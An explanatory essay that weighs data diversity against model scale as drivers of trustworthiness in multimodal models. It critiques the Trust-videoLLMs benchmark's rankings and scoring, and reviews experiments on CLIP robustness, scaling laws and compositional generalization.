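# Does data diversity matter more than model scale for the trustworthiness of multimodal models?

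## What is being compared, and how it can be tested

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about video clips. Researchers use the term trustworthiness for how far users can rely on a model, which covers truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. A developer who wants a more trustworthy model can make it larger by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or can train it on more varied data. In 2025 the video benchmark Trust-videoLLMs concluded that variety matters more. Whether that is right depends largely on what "variety", "size" and "matters more" mean, and on which kinds of evidence can separate the effect of variety from that of size.

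### How a multimodal model is built and trained

Most of the models that researchers have tested for trustworthiness have three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's text as one sequence and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder is often CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, or a close relative. Developers typically load the encoder with weights from earlier training and start only the connector from scratch, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026).

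Most of a multimodal model's advertised size comes from its language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a family of models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The two smallest models use a vision encoder with 300 million parameters, and the others use one with 400 million. Total size therefore grows more than a hundredfold across the family, while the encoder grows by only a third. Comparing these models tests the effect of a larger language model but shows almost nothing about the effect of a larger encoder.

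Data enters at several points. The encoder has already learned from captioned images, and the language model from text, before anyone joins them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe three further stages as common practice:

- **Image-text pretraining** aligns the parts. The Qwen team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more.
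- **Instruction tuning** uses examples of requests with good answers. Qwen3-VL had about 1.2 million of these, a third of them text only.
- **Preference and safety training** comes last. It rewards answers that people prefer, and it can teach the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Most open models of the time had received no careful training of this sort, Zhang and colleagues noted, with the Phi family as the exception.

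"More diverse training data" can refer to any of these datasets. A study that varies 100,000 instruction examples does not test the effect of varying the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

The three-part design is also becoming less common. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward early fusion, in which training includes images from the start, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that add visual data while the base model is still being trained. Most trustworthiness results predate these models and may not carry over to them unchanged.

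### Five dimensions of trustworthiness

The definitions below condense those in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper. The example failures are based on tasks from *MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which benchmarked 21 models.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example failure |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Errors of fact, whether they come from the model's own limits or from a misleading input | The model reports an object that the photograph does not contain |
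| Robustness | Steady performance when inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them | The model answers questions about ordinary photographs correctly but fails on infrared images |
| Safety | Avoiding toxic or harmful output | The model refuses a dangerous request in typed text but complies when a screenshot contains the same words |
| Fairness | Avoiding outcomes that disadvantage a group of users | The model's verdict on a person's competence for a job shifts with the gender or age visible in the photograph |
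| Privacy | Recognising and protecting personal data | The model reads out private details from someone else's picture |

The truthfulness failure in the table is a hallucination, a statement that the image or video does not support. The infrared case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

There is no strong reason to expect the same answer for all five dimensions. A model may need to have seen infrared images to recognise them, while refusing a request in a screenshot depends on training it to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that methods against hallucination did little to reduce safety risks, so the average over the five dimensions can rise while one of them does not improve.

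### Size, amount, variety and quality

Model scale is the number of parameters. Data size is the number of training examples or tokens, whatever they contain. Data diversity is how many different sources, concepts, combinations, groups, languages or tasks those examples cover. Data quality is how correct and useful each example is, for instance whether a caption describes its image.

The amount and diversity of data are easy to confuse because they usually grow together, but a dataset can be large without being diverse. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a trillion tokens that are all the word "the". In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse, and found a widespread belief that a dataset becomes diverse automatically once it is big enough. They argue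 that it does not, and that curators have to define diversity, collect data with it in mind, and check that they achieved it.

They also found that the makers meant different things by the word. Fifty-eight datasets claimed variety in what each example contains, 26 in where the examples come from, 18 in topic, 16 in the people represented and only 2 in the people who did the labelling. For multimodal models a slightly different division is more useful:

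- **Source**: where the material comes from. The Qwen team's video data mixes instructional clips, feature films and first-person recordings.
- **Concept**: which things appear at all, including rare animals, dishes and landmarks.
- **Combination**: what appears together with what. If nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, a model can come to treat grass as a sign of cows. This is a spurious correlation, and a cow on a beach exposes it. More photographs of cows on grass would not help.
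- **Demographic or cultural**: whose faces, homes and customs appear. Zhao and colleagues cite one dataset whose makers employed photographers across 63 countries.
- **Language**: in captions, questions and the writing inside images. For reading text in images, Qwen3-VL's developers added 29 languages to those its predecessor covered.
- **Task**: what the examples ask for, such as describing, counting, locating an object or parsing a document.

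A billion English captions from the web may cover many concepts but only one language, so "diverse" means little without saying what varies. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) criticizes research papers for often leaving the definition unclear. *The Vendi Score* (2022) and other papers offer numerical measures, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

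Quality is the hardest of the four to isolate, because data curation (selecting, filtering or rebalancing the training data) can raise or lower variety. The Qwen team looked for thinly covered regions of its image collection and added examples there, which raises variety. It also removed advertisements and clickbait, which probably raises quality and slightly reduces variety. Filtering can reduce variety more than this. Zhao and colleagues warn that keeping only the examples on which annotators agree tends to exclude the unusual ones. So when a curated dataset beats a raw one, the result alone does not show why.

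### Three meanings of "matters more"

"Matters more" can mean "better predicts which existing models will do well." Liu and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of 92 text-only language models, first from parameters and training tokens alone, then with other features of each model's design and data added. The extra features cut the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests the truthfulness of text models, guessing the median score was off by an average of 3.72 percentage points. Using scale alone reduced that error to 2.75 points, and using all the features reduced it to 2.29. But the added data features were mostly the shares of web text, code, books and similar sources, a measure of composition that is not quite the same as diversity.

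How well a factor predicts trustworthiness also depends on which models are in the sample. If they all have about 7 billion parameters, size will predict nothing, even if it matters a lot in general.

**It yields more for the same cost.** This is the reading a developer with a budget cares about, and for size against amount of data there is usable mathematics. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and fitted the formula

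L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting held-out data), N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training costs roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising L gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With their fitted values for early-fusion models, α = 0.301 and β = 0.335, the exponent is about 0.53. A tenfold budget should then buy about 3.4 times the parameters and 3 times the tokens. Neither factor wins; the developer should spend on both.

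This formula has no term for variety, but variety affects it indirectly. When Shukor and colleagues changed the mix of captions, illustrated documents and plain text, α moved between 0.253 and 0.328, so the mix altered how quickly adding parameters improved the model. C also excludes much of the cost of variety, which is spent on photographers, translators and licences. A fair same-cost comparison between diversity and scale would therefore have to measure cost in money rather than arithmetic operations.

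**One factor may matter more because the other cannot replace it.** In the formula above, even an infinitely large model still has the error B/D^β, which comes from limited data. One kind of data can also be a poor substitute for a very different kind. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) estimated how well different kinds replace each other, mainly in a model of 300 million parameters. For predicting image captions, one token of plain text was as useful as 0.013 caption tokens, so it took about 77 text tokens to replace one caption token. Plain text was a much better substitute for documents that interleave text and pictures, which are more similar to it. For predicting those documents, one plain text token was as useful as 1.34 tokens from the documents themselves.

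The readings can lead to different answers from the same data. If no model in a sample was trained on Amharic script, Amharic data predicts none of the differences between those models, yet adding parameters will not enable any of them to read an Amharic road sign.

### What counts as evidence

An invented example shows the main difficulty. Model A has 7 billion parameters and data collected up to 2023. Model B has 30 billion parameters and data collected up to 2025. On a test of truthfulness A scores 60 and B scores 72. It is tempting to credit the 12 points to size. The two models that would settle the matter, a small one with the new data and a large one with the old, do not exist, and their scores could have come out in any of these ways:

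| What drives the gain | 7B, old data | 7B, new data | 30B, old data | 30B, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the newer data | 60 | 70 | 62 | 72 |
| Mostly size | 60 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Only the two together | 60 | 60 | 60 | 72 |

The published scores, 60 and 72, are the same in every row. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes change together, so we cannot tell from the outcome which one is responsible. Newer data might also raise scores just because it contains the test. *FineVision* (2025) found that between 2% and 3% of the images in the training sets it used for comparison also appeared in common benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that training on the type of question a benchmark uses can also raise a score without making the model better in general.

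Rankings of released models are therefore the weakest evidence. The models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them offers little guidance for improvement, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers also often don't justify their design choices. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues argue in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) that this makes it hard to know which choices improved performance. If a smaller model outranks the largest one, that refutes the claim that the largest model always wins, but it doesn't establish why the smaller one did better.

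**Correlations across many models** are somewhat better, because an analyst can adjust for other factors. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusted for model family among text models and added release date as a stand-in for general progress. Release date did not improve the fit once the analysis included size, which is some evidence that size was not merely a proxy for newness in that study. But analysts can adjust only for factors that someone has recorded, and developers rarely publish how varied their data is. Liu and colleagues call their analysis observational and caution that open models are a selected group and that trends among them change over time.

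**Matched comparisons** use models that differ in one factor but are equal in the other recorded factors. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) recommends them after criticising an earlier study of language models that changed the tokenizers, model sizes and languages along with the amount of data. Researchers usually look for matched models from a single developer, and *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) found a clearer relation between size and accuracy among models from the same creator. But even these models can be less closely matched than they appear. For example, Qwen3-VL's developers trained their lightweight models partly on the outputs of stronger teacher models, so the small models inherit some of what the teachers learned. This would make size seem less important than it is.

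**Training runs that vary one factor** are the strongest evidence. For size, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) trained text models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on one Chinese corpus, because almost no suites of that kind exist outside English. For data, Liu and colleagues followed up their correlations by training models of 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results mostly matched the predictions, but one of the two truthfulness measures was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%, contrary to what was expected.

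Experiments on diversity need particular care because swapping one dataset for another may change the amount, quality and variety of data at once. A clean test would fix the number of examples and the filtering rules and change only one thing, such as the number of sources. Such runs are expensive, so researchers do them at small scale. The largest models in the two multimodal scaling studies above had about 4 billion active parameters, while the largest Qwen3-VL has 22 billion active and 235 billion in total. The fitted laws also predict loss, not whether a model describes a photograph honestly or refuses a dangerous request.

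## The benchmark that made the claim

The claim that data diversity matters more than size comes from Trust-videoLLMs, a benchmark ranking 23 released multimodal models that answer questions about video. A ranking of released models is the weakest of the kinds of evidence above. The benchmark's makers, most of them at Hefei University of Technology in China, trained no models of their own.

### Two versions of the finding

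In the first abstract of *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, dated 14 June 2025, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that open models were occasionally more truthful than commercial ones but less trustworthy overall, "with data diversity outperforming scale effects".

That phrase is missing from the version that the AAAI conference published on 14 March 2026, *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*. In it, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote that "scaling does not consistently improve performance" and that the results show a need for more diverse training data. The published paper gives no reason for the change, which happened at some point in those nine months.

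The first sentence ranks data diversity above model scale, while the second only reports that scale is unreliable and recommends more diversity. That recommendation may be good advice, but it is not a result. In the body of the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues mostly credit other factors. They hold that "architectural design and training strategies" matter more than the number of parameters, and they mention training data diversity mainly as a way to improve privacy protection.

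### What the benchmark tests

The test set has 6,955 videos, from five seconds to more than half an hour long. Some come from existing datasets. The team generated others with text-to-video tools, and collected and labelled the rest by hand. The five commercial models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Of the 18 open models, 13 have 7 or 8 billion parameters, one has 34 billion and four have 72 or 78 billion.

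| Dimension | Tasks | Aspects ranked | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 5 | 2 | Answer questions about the order of events in a clip |
| Robustness | 8 | 4 | Answer the same question after frames go missing or change places |
| Safety | 7 | 3 | Refuse to describe pornographic or violent footage |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 | Agree or disagree with a stereotype while a video plays |
| Privacy | 5 | 2 | Notice a passport or credit card in view |

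The score for multiple-choice tasks is accuracy. DeepSeek, a language model, often judges open-ended answers, and keyword matching identifies many of the refusals. Wang and colleagues then group the task scores into 13 aspects, rank the 23 models on each aspect, and give every model one overall rank.

The published paper contains no formula for combining the 13 ranks into an overall rank. A plain average does not reproduce the published order. InternVL2.5-78B has a better average rank over the 13 aspects than Gemini 1.5 Pro (7.8 versus 10.8), yet Gemini is fourth overall and InternVL fifth. A plain average would also move LLaVA-Video-72B from 15th to eighth. Averaging within each of the five dimensions first does not reproduce the order either. Small differences in overall rank therefore deserve little weight.

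### The evidence against size

Wang and colleagues single out Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which ranked ninth, ahead of "many larger models". It beat three of the five larger models of known size: LLaVA-Video-72B (15th), Oryx-34B (16th) and LLaVA-OneVision-72B (21st). It finished behind InternVL2.5-78B and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The commercial models can't be included in this comparison because their developers have not disclosed their sizes.

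Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks 18th and 22nd on the two truthfulness aspects. These are poor results for a major commercial product, but without a parameter count, we can't draw definite conclusions from them about the effect of model size.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's 22nd place is doubtful in any case. Trust-videoLLMs defines the score for that aspect as the average of two tasks, event understanding and hallucination. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.5% on the first and 43.8% on the second, but its combined score is listed as 15.6, which is too low to be their average. For at least 16 of the 18 open models, the combined score instead matches the average of hallucination and video description. That formula would give Gemini 1.5 Pro about 38 and put it in the middle of the table.

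In discussing scale, Wang and colleagues also point to event understanding, where LongVA-7B scored 75.5% and LLaVA-Video-72B scored 52.7%. But the task asks a model to choose the correct one of two descriptions of a cooking video, so guessing would score about 50%. Video-ChatGPT-7B had the best score, 90.7%, yet it scored 1.3% on questions about the order of events in other clips. Oryx-34B scored 22.3% and ShareGPT4Video-8B 12.5%, both far below chance. Scores like these probably reflect something other than understanding, such as a bias toward one answer (about 95% of Video-ChatGPT-7B's wrong answers on the hallucination task were "yes") or a reply format that the scoring misreads. This task is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about model size.

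### The evidence for diversity

The team did not measure the diversity of any model's training data, for example by counting its sources, concepts or languages, and did not retrain a model on more or less varied data. They proposed diversity as an explanation only after they had the scores.

The claim appears most directly in a test of noisy questions. The team took 100 videos and added spelling mistakes, grammatical errors or stray symbols to the questions about them. They noted that LLaVA-Video-72B did no better than LiveCC-7B, and inferred that robustness depends more on the diversity and noise tolerance of the training data than on parameter count. They wrote that noise lowered LLaVA-Video-72B's accuracy by 11.4 points, but the figures show that its accuracy rose from 45.7% with clean questions to 57.1% with each kind of noise. LiveCC-7B's accuracy also rose, from 68.4% to an average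 of 70.9%. So the larger model did not lose more accuracy to noise than the smaller one. It was less accurate even with clean questions, but the two models come from different families, so many differences between them could explain this.

One test used 250 aerial videos of events such as floods, fires and traffic accidents, filmed from a viewpoint that ordinary captioning datasets seldom include. On a composite caption score, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 27.9 and GPT-4o got 24.8. The team thought more diverse training data and better architecture were likely reasons for these scores. The data explanation is plausible, because a model trained on aerial views of cities should describe them better. But LLaVA-Video-72B, an open model, scored 26.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial one, scored only 15.0. Without a record of how much aerial footage each model was trained on, the data explanation remains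 a guess. LLaVA-Video-72B also beat LLaVA-Video-7B by 1.4 points, which the team attributed to scale.

An analyst could have learned more from the same models by adding training data composition as a predictor, as Liu and colleagues did for text models. That would work only for open models whose developers have described their datasets, and 18 models is a small sample for that kind of analysis.

### Larger and smaller models of the same family

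Two model families in the benchmark include a large and a small model of the same version, and these pairs are the closest it has to matched comparisons. The table gives their ranks among all 23 models, where 1 is best.

| Aspect | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-Video-72B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: perception and reasoning | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Truthfulness: event sequences and hallucination | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
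| Robustness: unfamiliar or noisy video | 12 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness: missing or shuffled frames | 16 | 21 | 14 | 18 |
| Robustness: deliberate tampering | 14 | 19 | 5 | 22 |
| Robustness: conflicting or misleading inputs | 1 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Safety: toxic output | 10 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| Safety: recognising unsafe content | 11 | 7 | 14 | 15 |
| Safety: deepfakes and jailbreaks | 8 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
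| Fairness: stereotypes and preferences | 13 | 6 | 23 | 22 |
| Fairness: across time and inputs | 8 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Privacy: recognising private content | 10 | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| Privacy: holding back private details | 7 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| **Published overall rank** | **7** | **9** | **15** | **22** |
| Plain average of the 13 ranks | 8.8 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 14.9 |

In both families, the larger model ranks higher overall and has the higher plain average. The larger LLaVA-Video model is ahead on 12 of the 13 aspects, while the two Qwen2.5-VL models split them seven to six. The larger Qwen model is better on every aspect of robustness and privacy, and the smaller one is better on every aspect of truthfulness and fairness.

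In a third candidate pair, Oryx1.5-7B ranks 12th and the larger Oryx-34B ranks 16th. But the smaller model is from a later version, and its lead may come from whatever the developers changed between versions, so the pair cannot isolate the effect of size.

The larger model does better in both pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are stronger evidence than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ninth place.

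The strongest exception is fairness in the Qwen family, where the 7B model ranks sixth and fourth and the 72B model ranks 13th and eighth. The task results behind those ranks are less clear. In response to videos of people of different ages, genders and occupations, the 72B model produced stereotypes 30.7% of the time, less often than the 7B model. But the 7B model agreed with only 6.5% of stereotyped statements shown alongside related videos, about as few as Claude 4 Sonnet.

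The results of another fairness task are hard to interpret. It tests whether a person's gender, age or skin tone affects a model's judgement of their profession, and reports the result as a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if no real link existed. A high p-value ordinarily means the test found no evidence of bias, but the team's commentary treats high values as a sign of persistent bias. Four models from four different developers, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also have exactly the same three p-values when the prompt includes no text description, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The Qwen pair is a reason to doubt that larger models are always fairer, but these measurements are too unreliable to show that smaller models are fairer.

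### What the ranks hide

Rankings don't show how far apart two models' scores are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranks first in perception and reasoning with 64.3 points, and the larger version ranks third with 62.0. On the other aspect of truthfulness, the smaller model leads by 47.0 to 46.7 because it described videos better. The larger model did better on hallucination, the other half of that score, by 46.1% to 41.5%.

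The differences are even smaller when frames are missing or shuffled. The 72B model lost 2.5 points and ranked 16th, while the 7B model lost 3.2 and ranked 21st. On a test of 200 videos, that five-place gap is a difference of one or two answers.

Other gaps are large. In one task the model judges the sentiment of a sentence while a video plays whose mood may match the sentence, contradict it or be unrelated. LLaVA-Video-72B was right 96% of the time and LLaVA-Video-7B 67%, and the smaller model fell to 56% when the moods conflicted. The larger and smaller Qwen2.5-VL models scored 94.0% and 92.7% overall. Size seems to have mattered a lot for LLaVA-Video and hardly at all for Qwen2.5-VL, perhaps because the smaller Qwen was already close to the maximum.

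Several robustness scores favour weak models because they measure how much accuracy a model loses when someone disturbs the input, and a model with low accuracy can't lose much. Video-ChatGPT-7B ranks last on both truthfulness aspects but fifth for missing or shuffled frames. In a video classification test, it got 1% right both before and after the team tampered with the videos, while GPT-4o fell from 69% to 64%. Video-ChatGPT-7B ranks ninth for deliberate tampering and GPT-4o 18th, even though GPT-4o classified far more of the tampered videos correctly. If larger models tend to be more accurate on clean video, this scoring puts them at a disadvantage.

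The overall rank also combines abilities that do not go together. LLaVA-Video-72B ranks first of the 23 models on unfamiliar or noisy video and last on stereotypes and preferences. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the overall rank and each aspect of robustness, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.72 for conflicting or misleading inputs, 0.31 for missing or shuffled frames, 0.03 for unfamiliar or noisy video, and 0.02 for deliberate tampering. Varied training data would most obviously help with unfamiliar footage, but a model's overall rank barely predicts how well it handles such footage.

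### How well size predicts the ranking

A rough check using the 18 open models pairs each of the five with 34 billion parameters or more with each of the 13 smaller ones, giving 65 pairs. The larger model has the better overall rank in 40 pairs (62%), against 50% expected by chance. With a plain average of the 13 ranks, the larger model does better in 43 pairs (66%). The 2026 wording is therefore right that size alone is a poor guide to a model's place in this ranking.

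Size may still have a substantial effect. InternVL2.5-78B ranks fifth and LLaVA-OneVision-72B ranks 21st, though they are nearly the same size, so other differences between models clearly matter a great deal and can hide a benefit from size. Data diversity may be one of those differences, but the ranking doesn't show which ones are responsible. *VMDT*, a second video benchmark, suggests that greater size may even help in some dimensions and hurt in others.

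The list of models is also out of date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have replaced all five commercial models with later generations. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL has succeeded Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 has succeeded InternVL2.5. Wang and colleagues released their testing tools so that others can add newer models. Using these tools to test the whole Qwen3-VL family would give more same-family comparisons than the original 23 models did.

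## The case for data diversity

The best evidence for diversity comes from experiments in which researchers trained their own image models, varying the training data and keeping most other things the same. These experiments support the argument that a model handles unfamiliar styles, backgrounds and combinations of features only if its training data varied in those ways, and that more data of the same kind does not make up for missing variety. In most of the experiments, researchers used CLIP encoders or small image classifiers, and they tested robustness to distribution shift more than any other aspect of trustworthiness.

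### Effective robustness

Accuracy on unusual images is hard to interpret alone, because models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on unusual images too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does under distribution shift than expected from its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

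The calculation starts with a set of baseline models, usually classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each baseline model has an ordinary accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs and a shifted accuracy on, for example, sketches of the same kinds of object. A curve β fitted through these points gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. For a new model f, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, give the formula

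ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

where ρ is effective robustness. For a real example, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a CLIP model that classified 68.34% of ImageNet photographs correctly. At that level the baseline curve predicts about 14% on sketches. The model scored 44.78%, so its effective robustness was about 31 percentage points.

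Suppose a developer enlarges an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 75% on photographs and from 15% to 20% on sketches, as the curve predicts. The larger model is better at recognizing sketches, but its effective robustness is still zero. The measure leaves out whatever a larger model gains through better ordinary accuracy, so it can make size look less useful than it is.

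### What made CLIP robust

CLIP's robustness surprised researchers. On ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP lost about 6. CLIP's developers had already reported that the size and architecture of their models did not affect this robustness. But CLIP still differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, learning from captions, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. (The contrastive loss is a training objective that pulls matching items, such as an image and its caption, together and pushes others apart.)

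They cited earlier work, by Taori and colleagues among others, which had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same curve. They concluded that the size of CLIP's training set, 400 million images, could explain its accuracy but not its height above the curve.

To test captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels, so they traced ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. On this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, they trained a CLIP-style model from the captions and a standard classifier from the labels. The classifier was more accurate overall (48.7% against 31.5%), so a fairer comparison uses a classifier trained on only 30% of the images, because its ordinary accuracy is close to the CLIP-style model's.

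| Test images | CLIP-style model, all images | Classifier, 30% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| Art and other renditions | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Sketches | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Objects at odd angles or in odd places | 9.1% | 6.0% |

Captions gave no consistent advantage, and neither model came near the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, trained on its full 400 million pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

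The next experiment instead removed most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models. YFCC-15M holds 14.8 million Flickr images with captions. Fang and colleagues first trained a model on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one class name. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both did much better on the shifted test sets than would be expected of models trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy.

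Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. None of the more than a hundred prompt variations tested increased effective robustness more than mixing random guesses into the model's answers could. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness.

After ruling out explanations other than the images themselves, Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training data was more diverse. The process of elimination is convincing, but the experiments don't establish that diversity was the cause, because the team changed the source of the images without measuring how varied each source was. ImageNet and YFCC also differ in how people selected and labelled the pictures. Variety is a reasonable guess at the difference that mattered, but adding sources does not reliably improve robustness. Nguyen and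 colleagues found in 2022 that a mixture of datasets tends to be about as robust as the average of its parts.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues disputed the idea that data explains nearly everything. They compared two models trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, VGG-16 from 2014 and the much newer VOLO-D5. VGG-16 had 25% accuracy on sketches and VOLO-D5 had 55%, so better design can evidently improve accuracy a lot without any new data.

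They also found that the amount of data mattered. A standard network's average accuracy on four shifted test sets rose from 42% with about 120,000 training images to 51% with twice as many, 66% with ten times as many and 70% with twenty times as many. But the larger training sets also drew on more sources, so variety grew too. When the team used ten times as many images from ImageNet alone, the average was 50.5%, against 65.5% for mixed data of the same size. This is good evidence that something other than amount mattered, though the comparison is imperfect because ImageNet's images cover 1,000 classes, while the mixed data concentrated on the 100 classes in the test.

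### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of variety more directly. They asked whether a model that has seen red squares and blue circles can recognise a red circle, an ability called compositional generalization.

The experiments use a grid of two concepts, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, which makes n² combinations. The training data includes each value in only k combinations, so it covers n × k cells of the grid. The test uses the remaining n × (n − k) cells. Images within each cell differ in other ways, such as position or background, so the researchers can vary the number of images and the number of combinations independently.

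With n = 3 and k = 2, models were almost perfect on combinations they had seen and often failed on the others. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. Accuracy usually fell much less for one of the two concepts than for the other. In a set of abstract shapes, for example, accuracy on orientation fell by only 3%.

Adding images of the same combinations did not solve this. The team raised the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000 on two datasets, and up to 120,000 on two others, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. However, this experiment used k = 1, which makes failure almost certain. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a model can learn the label "red" from the shape instead of the colour, and training on more red squares would not correct the mistake. A smaller test on photographs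 of real objects is more informative because it used n = 3 and k = 2, so the two concepts no longer predicted each other perfectly. More images did not help in that test either.

Adding combinations did help. In one comparison, a model trained on images of coloured digits scored 66.0% on unseen combinations when it had seen each digit in four of ten colours, and 95.1% when it had seen each digit in eight. A vision transformer, a different type of network, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. These results are among the cleanest in favour of diversity because both training sets had 60,000 images, so the gain came from the extra combinations.

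The benefit was not guaranteed, though. On the abstract shapes, the vision transformer reached only 66.0% after seeing each shape in 13 of 14 possible settings. With twice as many images (120,000), it scored 57.3%. The team chose the best version of each model by its test results, which somewhat inflates all these scores.

### How variety changes what a model learns

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the answer from them. Uselis and colleagues examined how these features changed as the share of combinations in the training data increased, and described three phases.

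When the training data included up to about 10% of combinations, the features were largely spurious. Even a new classifier trained on every combination could not reliably identify colour and shape from them, and accuracy on unseen combinations was no better than guessing. With 25% to 75%, a new classifier could identify both concepts, but the original model still got only 60% to 80% of unseen combinations right. Above 75%, the features became close to additive, so a red circle's features were roughly a "red" part plus a "circle" part. Accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most datasets.

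Additive features are useful because a model can work out new combinations by arithmetic. Write the features of colour i and shape j as

u(i, j) = a(i) + b(j)

Uselis and colleagues proved that if features have this form, and the parts for different values are sufficiently independent, then k = 2 is enough to classify every unseen combination correctly. The case of four colours and four shapes shows why. Their training pattern gives each colour two neighbouring shapes, and the last colour wraps around to the first shape:

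| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| **Blue** | unseen | seen | seen | unseen |
| **Green** | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |
| **Yellow** | seen | unseen | unseen | seen |

The model has seen eight combinations and must work out the other eight. To get a red triangle, start with a red circle, subtract a blue circle and add a blue triangle:

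(red + circle) − (blue + circle) + (blue + triangle) = red + triangle

The circle parts cancel, and so do the blue parts. All the other unseen cells follow in the same way:

- red star = red square − yellow square + yellow star
- blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square
- blue star = blue triangle − green triangle + green star
- green square = green star − yellow star + yellow square
- green circle = green triangle − blue triangle + blue circle
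- yellow circle = yellow square − red square + red circle
- yellow triangle = yellow star − green star + green triangle

This is impossible when k = 1. If the model has seen only a red square, a blue circle, a green triangle and a yellow star, no two examples share a colour or shape, so nothing cancels.

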